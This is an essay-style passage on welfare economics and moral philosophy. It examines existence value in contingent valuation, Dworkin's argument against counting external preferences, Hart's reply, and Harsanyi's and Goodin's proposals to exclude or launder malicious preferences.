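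In *Interpretation and Temporal Stability of CV Bids for Wildlife Existence*, the published version of the study, Stevens, More and Glass (1994) suggest that a payment meant as a fair share may be a lower bound on existence value, whereas a payment to a good cause may have little to do with the value of the resource. The lower bound holds for someone who would refuse to pay a share larger than what the eagles were worth to her. Someone who pays out of duty might not refuse, so her payment could exceed what the eagles were worth to her.

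### Answering as a citizen

People who offer a fair share may not be thinking about their own benefit. The philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguishes the consumer, who pursues personal wants, from the citizen, who considers what is good for the community. The economist Karine Nyborg argues that people may answer surveys as citizens judging a policy, in which case an analyst cannot simply add up their answers as amounts of personal benefit.

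In a simple example, a planned wetland reserve would be worth $10 to each of three neighbours. Each would offer $10 as a consumer, and the total of $30 is the reserve's benefit to them. If they answer as citizens who care equally about everyone, each might reason that the reserve does $30 worth of good and that it would be right to pay up to $30 for it. The total would then be $90, three times the benefit. If these citizens assume instead that all three would pay the same amount, each would again offer $10. The wording of the question can therefore change the total, as it did for Alice and Bob.

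Even when the question is carefully worded, a citizen's answer is an opinion about what society should do. Such opinions should not be added together, just as a patient should not take 30 milligrams of a drug because three doctors each recommended 10.

There is some evidence that people do answer this way. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann (2001), in *The Indifference Curve, Motivation, and Morality in Contingent Valuation*, discuss a survey in Atlanta about covering waste oil ponds in which migrating birds were dying. Respondents who read very different figures for how many birds the covers would save offered to pay much the same amounts. When David Schkade and John Payne repeated the survey and studied people's reasoning, they found that respondents most commonly accepted that something should be done and then tried to work out an appropriate amount. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann think people were judging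 the act of letting birds die through negligence rather than the size of the bird population. Respondents may instead have found the numbers hard to imagine. Under either explanation, the answers are a poor guide to how much each extra bird is worth.

If the answers are judgements about policy, it may make more sense to treat them as votes. Carson and Hanemann point out that multiplying the average answer by the population amounts to the Kaldor-Hicks test, while the median is the highest cost that a majority would approve. In one analysis of the 1989 wildlife survey that excluded protest answers, the average was about $15 and the median about $9. With those values, a programme costing $12 per household would pass the Kaldor-Hicks test but lose a majority vote.

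### Value without benefit

Aldred (1994), in *Existence Value, Welfare and Altruism*, proposes to limit existence value to the part that causes the trouble, which is the value a person puts on something beyond any change she expects in her own welfare. The pleasure of knowing that eagles exist then becomes a kind of use value, and the money people would pay out of commitment becomes existence value.

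An older objection is that there is no such remainder. Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson argued in 1989 that people who choose on ethical grounds get utility from living up to their own norms, so their motives are self-interested. Aldred replies that this confuses two meanings of utility. If utility only represents what a person prefers, she maximises it whatever she chooses, and this doesn't show whether she is better off. If it means her welfare, the claim needs evidence. A man who gives £100 to famine relief probably feels some satisfaction, but it would be surprising if that satisfaction were always worth £100 to him.

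Aldred's definition is clearer than the usual one, though it stretches the word "use" to cover a woman's delight in distant eagles. It also makes existence value hard to include in a total. Aldred says that existence value is not measured in units of welfare and is incommensurable with the benefits that are. He still opposes excluding it, because the Pareto principle concerns what people prefer, whatever their reasons, and because anyone who wants policy to respond to only some preferences should have to defend the distinction. He would have officials consider existence value figures alongside separate judgements about people's wellbeing. Binder (2020), in *Is Existence Value Appropriate for Regulatory Benefit–Cost Analysis?*, accepts both cost-benefit analysis and surveys of this kind, but concludes that including existence value makes an analysis less objective, its values harder to compare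 and its results less morally relevant.

### Putting a price on a conviction

The famine case, which Aldred takes from Alan Holland and John Roxbee Cox, is a good test of the proposal to count moral convictions at their money value. A man would pay £100 to support a project that will save 100 people from famine. Suppose the government cancels the project and sends him £100. If he had lost a benefit worth £100 to him, such as a holiday, the money would make up for it. It doesn't make up for the cancelled project, because the famine victims are the ones who lost, and so he is the wrong person to compensate under the Kaldor-Hicks test.

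Adding his £100 to the project's benefits would also distort the comparison with other projects, because the analyst should already have counted the 100 lives. If a second famine would kill as many people but has had no television coverage, fewer donors will feel a duty to relieve it, and its victims will seem to be worth less. If the analyst has left the victims out because they are foreigners, counting the donors' money at least gives the victims some weight, but it would be much better to count them directly.

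People with strong convictions may also refuse compensation. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann suggest that accepting money for an act one thinks wrong can feel like complicity in it. They describe an experiment in which people put prices on a small pine tree. When the experimenters said they would destroy any tree left in their possession, people valued the trees more highly, and the gap widened between what they would pay for a tree and what they would accept to give one up.

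This leaves an analyst with two bad options. Suppose a reservoir would flood an old burial ground, and a pensioner and a banker both consider this a desecration. If the analyst asks what they would accept to allow it, both may say that no sum would be enough, and either answer alone could then block the reservoir, however much other people would gain from it. If the analyst asks what they would pay to prevent it, the pensioner might say £5 and the banker £5,000, though their convictions may be equally strong and the banker's is no more likely to be correct. Neither figure helps to settle whether flooding the burial ground would be wrong, which is what they and their opponents disagree about.

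James Opaluch and Thomas Grigalunas, whose paper is in the same collection as Stevens's and whose work Exxon also funded, suggest one way to avoid asking people for a money value. After an oil spill, they would ask people how much restoration of nature would make up for the damage. This suits someone who believes that the polluter has a duty to repair the damage, but the answers don't show whether the restoration is worth its cost. People can also express a conviction without pricing it by voting, although votes also mix convictions with private interests.

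Offers of money made out of commitment can still justify a project if the people who made them pay for it. Suppose that 1,000 people believe they have a duty to save a marsh, and would together pay £50,000 to do it. If the marsh costs £40,000 and nobody else would lose from protecting it, the council can collect the money from them and buy it. They all prefer this to losing the marsh, whether or not they get any pleasure from it. But if the council uses their offers to justify a tax on the whole county, people who don't share the conviction will have to pay too, and the offers are no evidence that those people will get anything in return.

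## Dworkin's argument against external preferences and Hart's reply

When a planner adds up what people want, a person's belief that it is wrong to flood a burial ground counts as one more want, whether or not she is right. The political philosopher Brian Barry (1965), in *Political Argument*, distinguished want-regarding principles, which judge policies by how far people get what they want, from ideal-regarding principles, which judge them by some other standard. A want-regarding planner who counts the belief about the burial ground treats an ideal as a want. In a later essay, which Chang (2000) quotes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Barry says that a utilitarian would be rather eccentric to use someone else's judgment as an ingredient in his own judgment about social welfare.

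Ronald Dworkin thought that counting preferences about other people's lives was unfair as well as eccentric, even when it came to many kind preferences. He reached this view through two lawsuits, which he discussed in The New York Review of Books in February 1976 and again in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). In 1945 the University of Texas Law School rejected Sweatt because he was black. In 1970 DeFunis applied to the University of Washington's law school, which rejected him although his grades and test scores would have won him a place if he had belonged to one of several minority groups.

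Dworkin thought Texas had wronged Sweatt and Washington had not wronged DeFunis. But both schools could say that the community as a whole gained from their policies. Even unprejudiced officials in Texas might have reasoned that law firms would lose business if they hired black lawyers, or that alumni would give much less to a school that admitted black students. Dworkin accepted that such calculations might have been correct, so he had to explain why they couldn't justify keeping Sweatt out.

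### Two kinds of preference

Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant has a personal preference for segregation if he favours it because it improves his own chances, and an external preference if he favours it because he despises black people, though he may well have both.

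Dworkin's main example of a hostile external preference concerns scarce medicine. In it, many healthy citizens are racists and want a white patient to have the medicine even though a black patient needs it more. His example of a benevolent one is a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both. Some people who never swim want the pool because they approve of sport and admire athletes.

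Chang points out that the distinction between personal and external preferences depends on a narrow meaning of "goods". If satisfying one's preferences about other people is itself a good, the racist can say that he personally enjoys seeing the white patient treated, and every external preference becomes a personal one. Chang suggests that Dworkin may have meant only a person's own sensory or physical experiences.

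A drawback of the narrow meaning is that it seems to leave out sympathy as well. Dworkin describes a supporter of the pool as taking pleasure in another person's being able to swim, but still classes the preference as external. Ng would count that pleasure, since it is part of the supporter's own happiness.

### The argument from equality

Dworkin begins by saying that many people find utilitarianism attractive because it seems to treat everyone as an equal. He means that it shows everyone equal concern, which may require giving people different amounts. For example, if one child is dying of a disease that only makes another uncomfortable, a parent doesn't show them equal concern by tossing a coin for the last dose of a drug. A utilitarian gives scarce medicine to whoever is sickest, without asking who is worthier. Similarly, a utilitarian supports the theatre if enough people want strongly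 enough to go to it, whatever anyone thinks of their taste.

Counting external preferences changes what a person's success depends on. Suppose a town must choose between a theatre and a swimming pool. Fifty people want to go to the theatre, 40 want to swim, and 20 would do neither but admire athletes. If they all care equally strongly, the theatre wins by 50 to 40 when the town counts only personal preferences, but the pool wins by 60 to 50 when it also counts the admirers' preferences. The result would be the same if those 20 people didn't care about athletes but thought the theatre immoral. In both cases, the theatre-goers lose because of what other people think of them or of the swimmers.

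Dworkin's argument rests on the premise that a community does not treat people as equals if their share depends on how much others respect or like them. So a utilitarian argument loses its egalitarian character when external preferences decide the outcome, and utilitarians should count only personal preferences. In the medicine example, the black patient loses to someone who needs the medicine less, and the more his neighbours look down on him, the greater his need would have to be for him to get it.

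Dworkin adds that the racist distribution of medicine is self-defeating for a utilitarian, because another distribution would better satisfy people's preferences about their own treatment. Chang correctly replies that this is a problem only for someone who already judges the outcome by personal preferences.

The theatre-goers might have admirers too, and if everyone attracted the same amount of goodwill, counting it would change nothing, as in the village where everyone cared equally about everyone else. Dworkin replies that the people whom external preferences harm may be unable or unwilling to form preferences of their own that would restore the balance.

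Dworkin welcomed what his argument implies about laws against homosexuality. The majority's wish for such laws is an external preference, so a utilitarian who counts only personal preferences gives it no weight. This answers critics, who often say that a utilitarian must enforce these laws if the majority wants them strongly enough. John Stuart Mill's view that governments shouldn't enforce popular morality then follows from utilitarianism instead of conflicting with it.

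Dworkin's argument also excludes kind preferences about other people, which is harder to accept. Michael Winger, a reader, objected that welfare programmes and charity must depend on external preferences. Replying in The New York Review of Books in July 1976, Dworkin said that he had nothing against holding such preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without some. He objected to treating their popularity as a justification. In his view, a welfare programme could be justified because it satisfies more personal preferences than it frustrates, or because it is fair, which he calls an ideal argument. If most voters sympathise with the poor, the programme is more likely to pass, but their sympathy does not help justify it.

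Ideal arguments also gave Dworkin a way to defend Washington's policy. The claim that a more equal society is better is a moral one, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how many people agree. Texas couldn't use that claim to defend segregation.

In practice, nobody can tell how much of a vote came from external preferences. Dworkin therefore wanted to give people rights to the liberties that such preferences are most likely to threaten, including freedom of speech and freedom in sexual relationships. He saw no similar right to contract to work more than ten hours a day, because he could think of no reason to expect external preferences to be behind a law against such contracts.

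### Hart's reply

H.L.A. Hart answered Dworkin in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979, reprinted in Nino's *Rights*, 1992). Dworkin had called the admirers' support for the swimmers "a form of double counting". To Hart, double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. But in the town, each of the 110 people has one preference, and the town counts it once. If it ignores the 20 admirers, it fails to treat them as equals, and Hart thinks this "undercounting" is presumably just as bad. Edwin Baker had made a similar objection in 1978, calling it "half counting".

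Hart's example is the 1967 reform of England's law on homosexuality. The votes of liberal heterosexuals, who wanted other people to have a freedom they would never use themselves, may well have tipped the balance. Hart asks how anyone could complain that counting these voters' preferences was unfair.

Dworkin could reply that the reform didn't need the liberals' external preferences. If a utilitarian leaves out external preferences on both sides, gay men's strong personal wish for the freedom outweighs the little personal interest others have in denying it. Hart still seems right that counting the liberals' preferences didn't wrong their opponents, because this reply shows only that Dworkin's rule gives the right result in such a case.

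Hostile preferences require a different argument, because they need not give extra support to anyone's personal preference. When a majority bans something that a minority wants to do, Dworkin's complaint must be that the ban treats the minority as inferior. Hart replies that the majority's preferences are then wrong because they deny other people liberty and respect, not merely because they are about other people.

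Hart also denies that losing such a vote is always an insult. The message to the losers may only be "You and your supporters are too few." A majority that thinks a minority is living sinfully may want to stop this out of concern for people it regards as equals. In a working democracy the losers can go on arguing, as the reformers in England did after several defeats. Hart accepts that prejudice can unite a majority into a bloc that never gives a despised minority a fair hearing, but he doesn't blame this on the counting of external preferences.

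His message is much less convincing to the patient who needs the medicine. The patient would learn that he must find more supporters if he wants treatment, which is the kind of dependence that Dworkin objects to. The objection also doesn't require contempt. Nobody thought less of Ann, the newcomer, but she lost her physiotherapy to Ben because he had friends in the city and she didn't. If she has a complaint, Hart's point about the content of hostile preferences can't explain it, because Ben's friends wanted only something good for him.

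Hart is more persuasive about liberty. If people have rights only to protect them from external preferences, they will have fewer rights as their society becomes more tolerant. They will also have none against a tyrant who never claimed to serve the general welfare. Dworkin had said that this was only one possible ground for rights, but Hart doubts that it works even as one ground among others. Personal preferences can threaten liberty too, for example when people want to silence a speaker who they fear will damage their prosperity.

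Hart also denies that inequality is the main thing wrong with religious persecution. If a tyrant banned one religion and then banned them all, he would be treating everyone alike, but the evil would be greater. By contrast, the wrong of giving Brahmins two votes would disappear if everyone had one vote. Hart concludes that freedom of worship needs a defence based on its importance in people's lives. Someone could accept this and still leave external preferences out of a utilitarian calculation, so Hart's argument is a better objection to Dworkin's theory of rights than to his view about which preferences to count.

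### Dworkin's answer

In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin considered whether censorship might be wrong even if pornography makes the community worse off in the long run. Chang quotes the version in *A Matter of Principle* (1985), where Dworkin gives an argument about consistency and says that the phrase about double counting was meant only "to summarize the argument, not to make it".

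Dworkin imagines a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews to have fewer, simply because of who they are. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences should have equal weight, so they must believe that the Nazi is wrong. Dworkin infers that they can't be as neutral about the Nazi's preference as about a preference for the theatre, because they and the Nazi hold directly rival views about how much other people's preferences should count.

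Chang thinks a utilitarian who counts the Nazi's preference is in an awkward position but isn't contradicting himself. He can believe that a theory is false, try to talk people out of it, and still hold that they gain when they get what they want. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell similarly reject fairness as a principle for judging policies but would count people's "tastes for fairness" like any other tastes. Chang objects that such a utilitarian becomes partly a pollster. If a theory is popular enough, he may have to sacrifice some people's personal interests to it even though he thinks it is false.

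Even if the argument from consistency works, it covers the wrong set of preferences. It rules out any preference based on a theory other than utilitarianism, including preferences based on John Rawls's theory of justice, which poses little threat to equality. And it doesn't rule out the preferences of the people who admire athletes, or of a white man who is glad when black people do well but gladder when white people do. These people like some people more than others, but they may have no theory at all.

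Baker would exclude only preferences that deny people's equal worth. That would exclude the Nazi's preference and keep those of Rawls's followers, but it may also keep many of the preferences Dworkin wanted to exclude. Larry Alexander, whom Chang also cites, notes that someone can believe that heterosexuality is the only moral form of sexuality, or that women shouldn't do certain jobs, without thinking that men and women differ in moral worth.

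Chang proposes appealing to the purpose of utilitarianism. If its purpose is to show equal concern for everyone, an impartial observer would give no weight to preferences based on unequal concern, whether or not they rest on a theory. This would exclude preferences based on partial sympathy as well as Nazi preferences. Eric Rakowski has objected that a utilitarianism without external preferences "forsakes its motivating idea". Chang replies that this is true only if the motivating idea is that the right principles are those self-interested people would choose if they didn't know their own desires and abilities. He thinks utilitarians can start from equal concern instead.

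The disagreement is therefore over Dworkin's premise that people are not treated as equals if their share depends on how others regard them. Hart doesn't deny that external preferences can change who wins, or that utilitarians are committed to counting everyone equally. As with Ng's example of the selfish man and the woman who cares about him, the question is what a planner should count equally. Neither Hart nor Dworkin can settle this by appealing to equality, because each interprets it in a way the other rejects.

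Dworkin's interpretation seems the better one for dividing things that people need. The charge of undercounting is much weaker once the rule applies to everyone. The 20 admirers have no say in the choice between the pool and the theatre because they would use neither, but their wishes would count as much as anyone's if the town were considering a library that they would use. The swimmers' opinions of the theatre don't count either. If the town counts everyone's external preferences, people who have few friends or belong to an unpopular group will tend to lose repeatedly for reasons unrelated to their own needs.

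### Choosing one's company

Personal and external preferences are hardest to tell apart when people have preferences about whom they spend time with. A white student who wants only white classmates has a personal preference, since it concerns his own experience at school. But Dworkin calls such a preference parasitic on external ones, because students like this often hold it only out of racist conviction or contempt for black people. If Texas counts it, black applicants lose because others think little of them, just as they would if Texas counted the contempt directly.

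Dworkin extends the point to arguments based only on personal benefits. Suppose that segregated factories run more efficiently, and that the extra wealth gives everyone better food and housing. Segregation produces these benefits only because the workers are prejudiced. Dworkin's test is whether the same disadvantage to black people would have been justified without the prejudice. He thinks that where prejudice is widespread, nobody could ever show that it would have been, so no utilitarian argument for putting the victims of that prejudice at a disadvantage can be fair.

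The test doesn't rule out every policy that hurts a minority. Dworkin imagines a government that lets unemployment rise to reduce inflation. Employers dismiss black workers first out of prejudice, but the government's argument for the policy doesn't rely on that prejudice, so his objection doesn't apply. The test also lets a white applicant's wish to face less competition count, since it is a purely personal preference. But that wish does little to support Texas's case for segregation. Each place that segregation gives to a white applicant is one that a black applicant might have had, and there is no reason to think that white applicants want places more.

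Dworkin applied the same standard to preferences that one might expect him to favour. Some black people prefer black lawyers, and he accepted that arguments for Washington's policy that appeal to this preference rely, at least indirectly, on external preferences. He thought the other arguments for the policy were strong enough on their own.

Chang objects that the idea of parasitic preferences excludes too much. Dworkin says a utilitarian should not count someone's preference for having less of a good provided that other people will have more, because it depends on a moral or political theory. But suppose a woman lives simply so that other people will have more. A planner who ignores her reason will think she consumes too little, and will see a benefit in any policy that makes her consume more. He will also want environmentalists to spend less time recycling if they do it out of conviction.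 Kaplow and Shavell add the example of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the fee alone, but does so because she enjoys pleasing her audience. A planner who left out her pleasure would conclude that she shouldn't perform. Dworkin presumably didn't mean to endorse these conclusions.

Chang's solution is to count moral convictions when they affect what people want in their own lives, but not when they are about how other people should live. Someone who objects to pornography on moral grounds may have a legitimate reason to want it out of shop windows, where she can't avoid seeing it, but her disapproval is no reason to stop other people from reading it at home. Dworkin also allowed such preferences to support limits on public display. According to Chang, he seems to have done so only because nobody can separate the moral condemnation in people's distaste from the rest of it.

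Dworkin drew the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty in the case of segregation. Because nobody could separate the prejudice from the rest of white people's preferences, he refused to let any of those preferences justify segregation. This may be because the losers give up more under segregation. A rule about shop windows makes pornography a little harder to buy, while segregation kept Sweatt out of the state's law school.

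Chang's solution needs a further condition to handle the white student, whose preference is also about his own life. The woman who lives simply takes nothing from anyone, but the student can get the classmates he wants only if the school turns other people away. It therefore seems reasonable to ask where a personal preference comes from only when someone uses it to justify a burden on the people it is about. This condition would require an inquiry into motives for the student's preference, but not for the simple life, the recycling or the opera singer.

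The same condition helps with people who want to live among their own group. An elderly immigrant may want neighbours who speak her language without thinking less of anyone else. A council can count her wish when it decides where to open a day centre, and she can act on it by moving to a street where her friends live. But if the residents of that street ask the council to stop outsiders from buying houses there, the council has to consider whether they would still want this if they thought as well of the outsiders as of each other. It can't just take their word for it, since people who despise outsiders can also say that they only like familiar company. Where prejudice is common, the council would do better to follow Dworkin and give the request no weight, even though some of the residents may want only what the elderly immigrant wants.

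## Harsanyi's exclusions and the filtering of preferences

Dworkin was not a utilitarian, and he wanted to limit what utilitarian arguments could justify. John Harsanyi, an economist who spent much of his career defending utilitarianism, also came to think that some preferences about other people shouldn't count. In 1977 he excluded hostile preferences. Within about ten years he had accepted Dworkin's wider rule, which also excludes kind ones.

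### A sum of personal preferences

Harsanyi worked out his theory in papers of 1953 and 1955 and restated it in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He thinks each person has two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour. They need not be selfish, but most people give more weight to themselves, their families and their friends than to strangers. Moral preferences are the ones a person has when they force themselves to be impartial, which Harsanyi says may be very rare.

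To find someone's moral preferences, he imagines them choosing between two societies without knowing who they would be in either. If each society has n members and they have an equal chance of being any of them, a rational chooser will maximise their expected utility, which is

W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n.

Moral preferences therefore rank societies by the average of everyone's utility.

His other argument doesn't need an imagined choice. Suppose that everyone's personal preferences satisfy the usual axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and that the moral preferences of the person judging do too. Suppose also that the judge morally prefers A to B whenever at least one person personally prefers A and nobody personally prefers B. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that W must then be a weighted sum,

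W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

in which every weight is positive. If the judge must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal.

The U's in these formulas include people's love for their families and friends. Harsanyi says that moral preferences always give everyone's interests the same weight, but his sum doesn't do this if a person's interests are their private utility. Someone with an equal chance of being Ann, Ben or either of Ben's two friends would expect 10/4 = 2.5 units of utility if Ann got the physiotherapy and 12.8/4 = 3.2 if Ben did, so they would choose Ben. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reads the theorem as applying most intuitively to self-regarding preferences. Restricting it to those preferences would avoid the problem, but Harsanyi didn't do so in 1977.

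Hostile preferences enter the same sum, and they can be strong. Harsanyi treats the risks people are willing to take for something as a sign of how much they want it. His example is a person who risks their life escaping a despotic government to get a university education. By the same measure, a man who risks a long prison sentence to injure an enemy has a very strong preference for doing so.

### From malice to all external preferences

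Harsanyi first corrects preferences for mistakes. He believes that only a person's own wants can determine what is good for them, but that people's behaviour may reflect false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. He would therefore count a person's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. He later calls these informed preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (Harsanyi, 1992). His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for an ineffective drug because he wrongly thinks it is the best one. Ron's informed preference is for the drug that would cure him.

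Correcting mistakes may also remove some hostility. If a man opposes a refugee hostel only because he wrongly believes it will bring crime, he has no informed preference against it. But his neighbour may know all the facts and still oppose the hostel out of hatred for refugees.

In 1977 Harsanyi excluded preferences based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", like the neighbour's, even when they are true preferences. He argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of ill will. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded and has no claim to be considered. In a book published the same year, which Chang quotes, Harsanyi called a utility function without these preferences "censored",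 as opposed to one merely "corrected" for mistakes.

The list is hard to apply. The inequality-averse people whom Fehr and Charness describe are hostile to a stranger who is ahead of them and kind to one who is behind. Harsanyi's rule would seem to exclude the hostility as envy and keep the kindness, though both may come from the same belief about fairness. Excluding resentment is also awkward, because a burglary victim who wants the burglar punished may have a reasonable grievance. Harsanyi knew that he had no general test. He mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who would respect only legitimate interests, but says Nelson never gave a clear criterion for them and that a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward.

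Harsanyi later adopted a simpler rule, endorsing Dworkin's position in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988). Chang quotes him as writing that "the very nature of utilitarian ethics suggests the exclusion of all external preferences", which covers altruistic preferences as well as hostile ones. He had apparently reached this view by 1986, because the 1992 paper cites an article from that year in support of it.

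Harsanyi still believed that people could be altruistic. The 1992 paper argues that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness and only secondarily for their own. It also accepts that a parent's utility can include the family's wellbeing. The parent's concern drops out only when a planner adds up everyone's utilities. A person's contribution to the social total is therefore no longer simply that person's utility, a large change to a theory that began by averaging utilities.

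### The despised minority and the torturer

In his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of why a utilitarian might want to exclude some preferences. He imagined a proposal to remove a racial minority that does the other citizens no particular harm and may even do them a little good. The other citizens are so prejudiced that merely knowing the minority is there makes them very uncomfortable, and any programme to change their attitudes would be slow and ineffective.

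Suppose that this would cost each of m people an amount of utility h, and would relieve each of N prejudiced citizens by a much smaller amount s. Removing the minority increases total utility if Ns is greater than mh, or in other words if

N/m > h/s.

If each victim loses a thousand times what each bigot gains, removing the victims increases total utility when there are more than a thousand bigots for every victim. Expelling a community of 5,000 would therefore increase total utility if ten million bigots wanted it gone.

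Chang describes an example from Amartya Sen that compares two ways of reaching the same utilities. In state x, one person is poor and the other is rich. In state y, the government has moved some of the rich person's wealth to the poor one. In state z, the government has instead let the poor person torture the rich one, and the poor person enjoys it.

| | Initial state (x) | Redistribution (y) | Torture (z) |
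|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer person | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Richer person | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 15 |

Sen uses the term welfarism for the view that only people's utilities matter in judging outcomes. A welfarist must judge y and z equally good, and both better than x if the total is what matters. Giving extra weight to the worse off wouldn't separate y from z either, since their columns are identical. Sen's example is therefore a problem for any welfarist theory, while Williams's is a problem for adding up utilities.

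### Hare's reply

The utilitarian R.M. Hare answered examples of this kind in "Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism", which Sen and Williams also reprinted. He concedes that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all their suffering, a utilitarian should satisfy it. But he thinks it obvious that no actual Nazi had such an intense desire. He says much the same about sadists. Their victims normally suffer more than the sadists enjoy, sadists can often find substitute pleasures or even recover, and indulging them would have enormous side effects.

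Hare also tries to explain why the examples seem so damaging. People learn fairly simple moral principles when they are young, and they need them for decisions they must make under stress and with little information. Someone with unlimited time and complete knowledge could work out the right answer to any case, however strange. Hare thinks our ordinary reactions are reliable only for situations we are likely to meet, so it is no objection to utilitarianism that they clash with its answer to a fantastic case.

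This does not answer Williams's example, in which the bigots need only be numerous. Chang makes this point against Hare. Harsanyi had made it in 1988, when he accepted that killing all the Jews would maximise social utility if there were enough Nazis for each victim. Giving hostile satisfactions less weight doesn't solve the problem. If they count for a tenth as much, the necessary ratio of bigots to victims is ten times higher, but a large enough majority can still reach it. Chang therefore argues for giving them no weight at all.

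Hare might say that such a ratio is still a fantasy. Chang replies that careful thought may confirm our ordinary reaction instead of correcting it. He adds that hostile preferences could easily tip the balance in everyday decisions, such as whether to tighten an immigration rule. The US Supreme Court dealt with such preferences in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), when it ruled that a state could not deny a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The Court said that the law cannot give effect to private prejudices, even though they may be beyond its reach.

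Hare also suggested that institutions should push people to give up harmful desires, in the hope that they would soon change. Kaplow and Shavell similarly argue that policies which go against some people's current preferences could change those preferences, and so may raise social welfare in the long run. But as Chang says, genocide is wrong whether or not the people who want it could change their minds.

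Sen's example is even harder for Hare to answer, because its force doesn't depend on how often such cases occur. If y is better than z, utilities leave out something that matters. J.J.C. Smart, Williams's co-author, accepted the consequence. According to Chang, he held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that sadism repels us because sadists in our world invariably do harm. But the table already includes all the harm to the victim, and z still seems much worse than y.

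### Laundering before rights

One response is to stop relying on utilities and protect people with rights. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, calls this premature and argues that we should try to launder "dirty" preferences before we give up on preferences. A bare utility number does not distinguish a starving person's relief at being fed from the same person's pleasure in cruelty. But Goodin thinks there is much more to people's preferences than such numbers show, and Chang cites his observation that facts about why people want things are still facts about their utilities.

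In Sen's example, laundering means that the planner still adds up what people want but leaves out the three units of utility that the poorer person gets from torture. That person's utility in z falls from 7 to 4 and the total falls from 15 to 12, which makes z worse than both x and y.

Rights are still needed even if preferences are laundered. If a kidnapper tortures someone for a ransom, his desire for money is not malicious, so it passes Harsanyi's 1977 filter. A right against torture protects the victim whatever the kidnapper's motive, and however many people would share the ransom. Laundering can also affect decisions too small for anyone to have a right to a particular outcome. A council deciding where to put a bus stop can ignore residents who object to it only because refugees would use it. But the council would have to know why they object, and Dworkin turned to rights partly because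 votes do not reveal this.

### What a filter assumes

A utilitarian who launders preferences needs a reason for choosing one filter over another, and Harsanyi's equal-chance argument does not provide one. Someone with an equal chance of being any citizen of Williams's country would weigh a very large chance of being a relieved bigot against a tiny chance of being expelled, and would choose the expulsion if there were enough bigots.

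Harsanyi describes this chooser as a modern version of Adam Smith's impartially sympathetic observer. But the chooser needs only enough sympathy to imagine being someone else, with that person's tastes and circumstances. A person can imagine a torturer's pleasure accurately without wanting him to have it. The case for excluding malice depends on sympathy that involves wishing someone well, which plays no part in the equal-chance argument.

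Even Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill is incomplete. If goodwill towards a man means wanting him to get what he wants, it gives us some reason to satisfy his malice, although his victim's suffering will usually outweigh that reason. Harsanyi says that goodwill gives us no obligation at all to satisfy malice, so he must mean a kind of goodwill that already distinguishes the wants that deserve our help from those that don't. This is a sensible moral view, but it goes beyond the idea that a person's own wants determine what is good for them.

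Williams suggested an argument that relies only on utilitarian standards. Apart from upsetting the majority, the minority does no harm, so a utilitarian has no other reason to remove it. A thoroughgoing utilitarian who disliked the minority would therefore regard his dislike as irrational and discount it, and he should do the same with other people's dislike when he makes calculations about society. The first step is the weak point, because a utilitarian who believes that all feelings count will not agree to ignore the majority's feelings when judging whether to remove the minority, and so may not accept that the dislike is irrational.

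The argument also excludes the wrong feelings. Williams applies it to a man called Jim, whom a captain has invited to shoot one captive so that the others will live. If shooting is the right choice when Jim's feelings are left out, his horror at killing someone is irrational by utilitarian standards and counts for nothing. But a torturer who enjoys other people's pain, and has no opinion about whether they matter, does not hold an irrational view, so his pleasure would still count.

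Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, starts instead from what wellbeing is. He suggests that a preference is relevant to someone's wellbeing only if it is self-interested, rational and well informed. Moral preferences must pass a separate test of impartiality. A planner adding up wellbeing can then leave out a bigot's wish that a minority should leave a distant city, and a kind person's wish that it should stay, without judging either of them. This filter depends less on a prior moral theory than any other discussed here. However, if the torturer wants the enjoyment for himself, his preference is self-interested, so Adler's condition alone would not exclude it.

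To exclude the torturer's enjoyment, a utilitarian has to say that something can be good for a person without giving anyone else a reason to provide it. Chang accepts this and calls his theory consequentialist, because it judges policies by their results, but no longer utilitarian or welfarist in Sen's sense, because it takes account of where people's utility comes from. Giving up those labels seems worthwhile, since Harsanyi's theory relied on a moral premise too, the requirement to treat everyone alike.

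Harsanyi's views about rules suggest one way to avoid the extra premise. As a rule utilitarian, he judged actions by the moral rules that would do the most good if all utilitarians followed them. He thought people should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, partly because people need to be able to plan and feel secure. A rule against counting hatred could have similar benefits. Minorities would have less to fear, and no group could get its way by hating its opponents more intensely. Williams also notes that giving weight to irrational feelings encourages them.

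If these benefits are greater than everything the bigots lose, a utilitarian can adopt the rule without calling any satisfaction worthless. This is a good argument in most real societies. But in a country with a large enough majority whose prejudice would never fade, the bigots' losses would exceed the benefits, and a utilitarian would have to reject the rule.

### Malice without kindness

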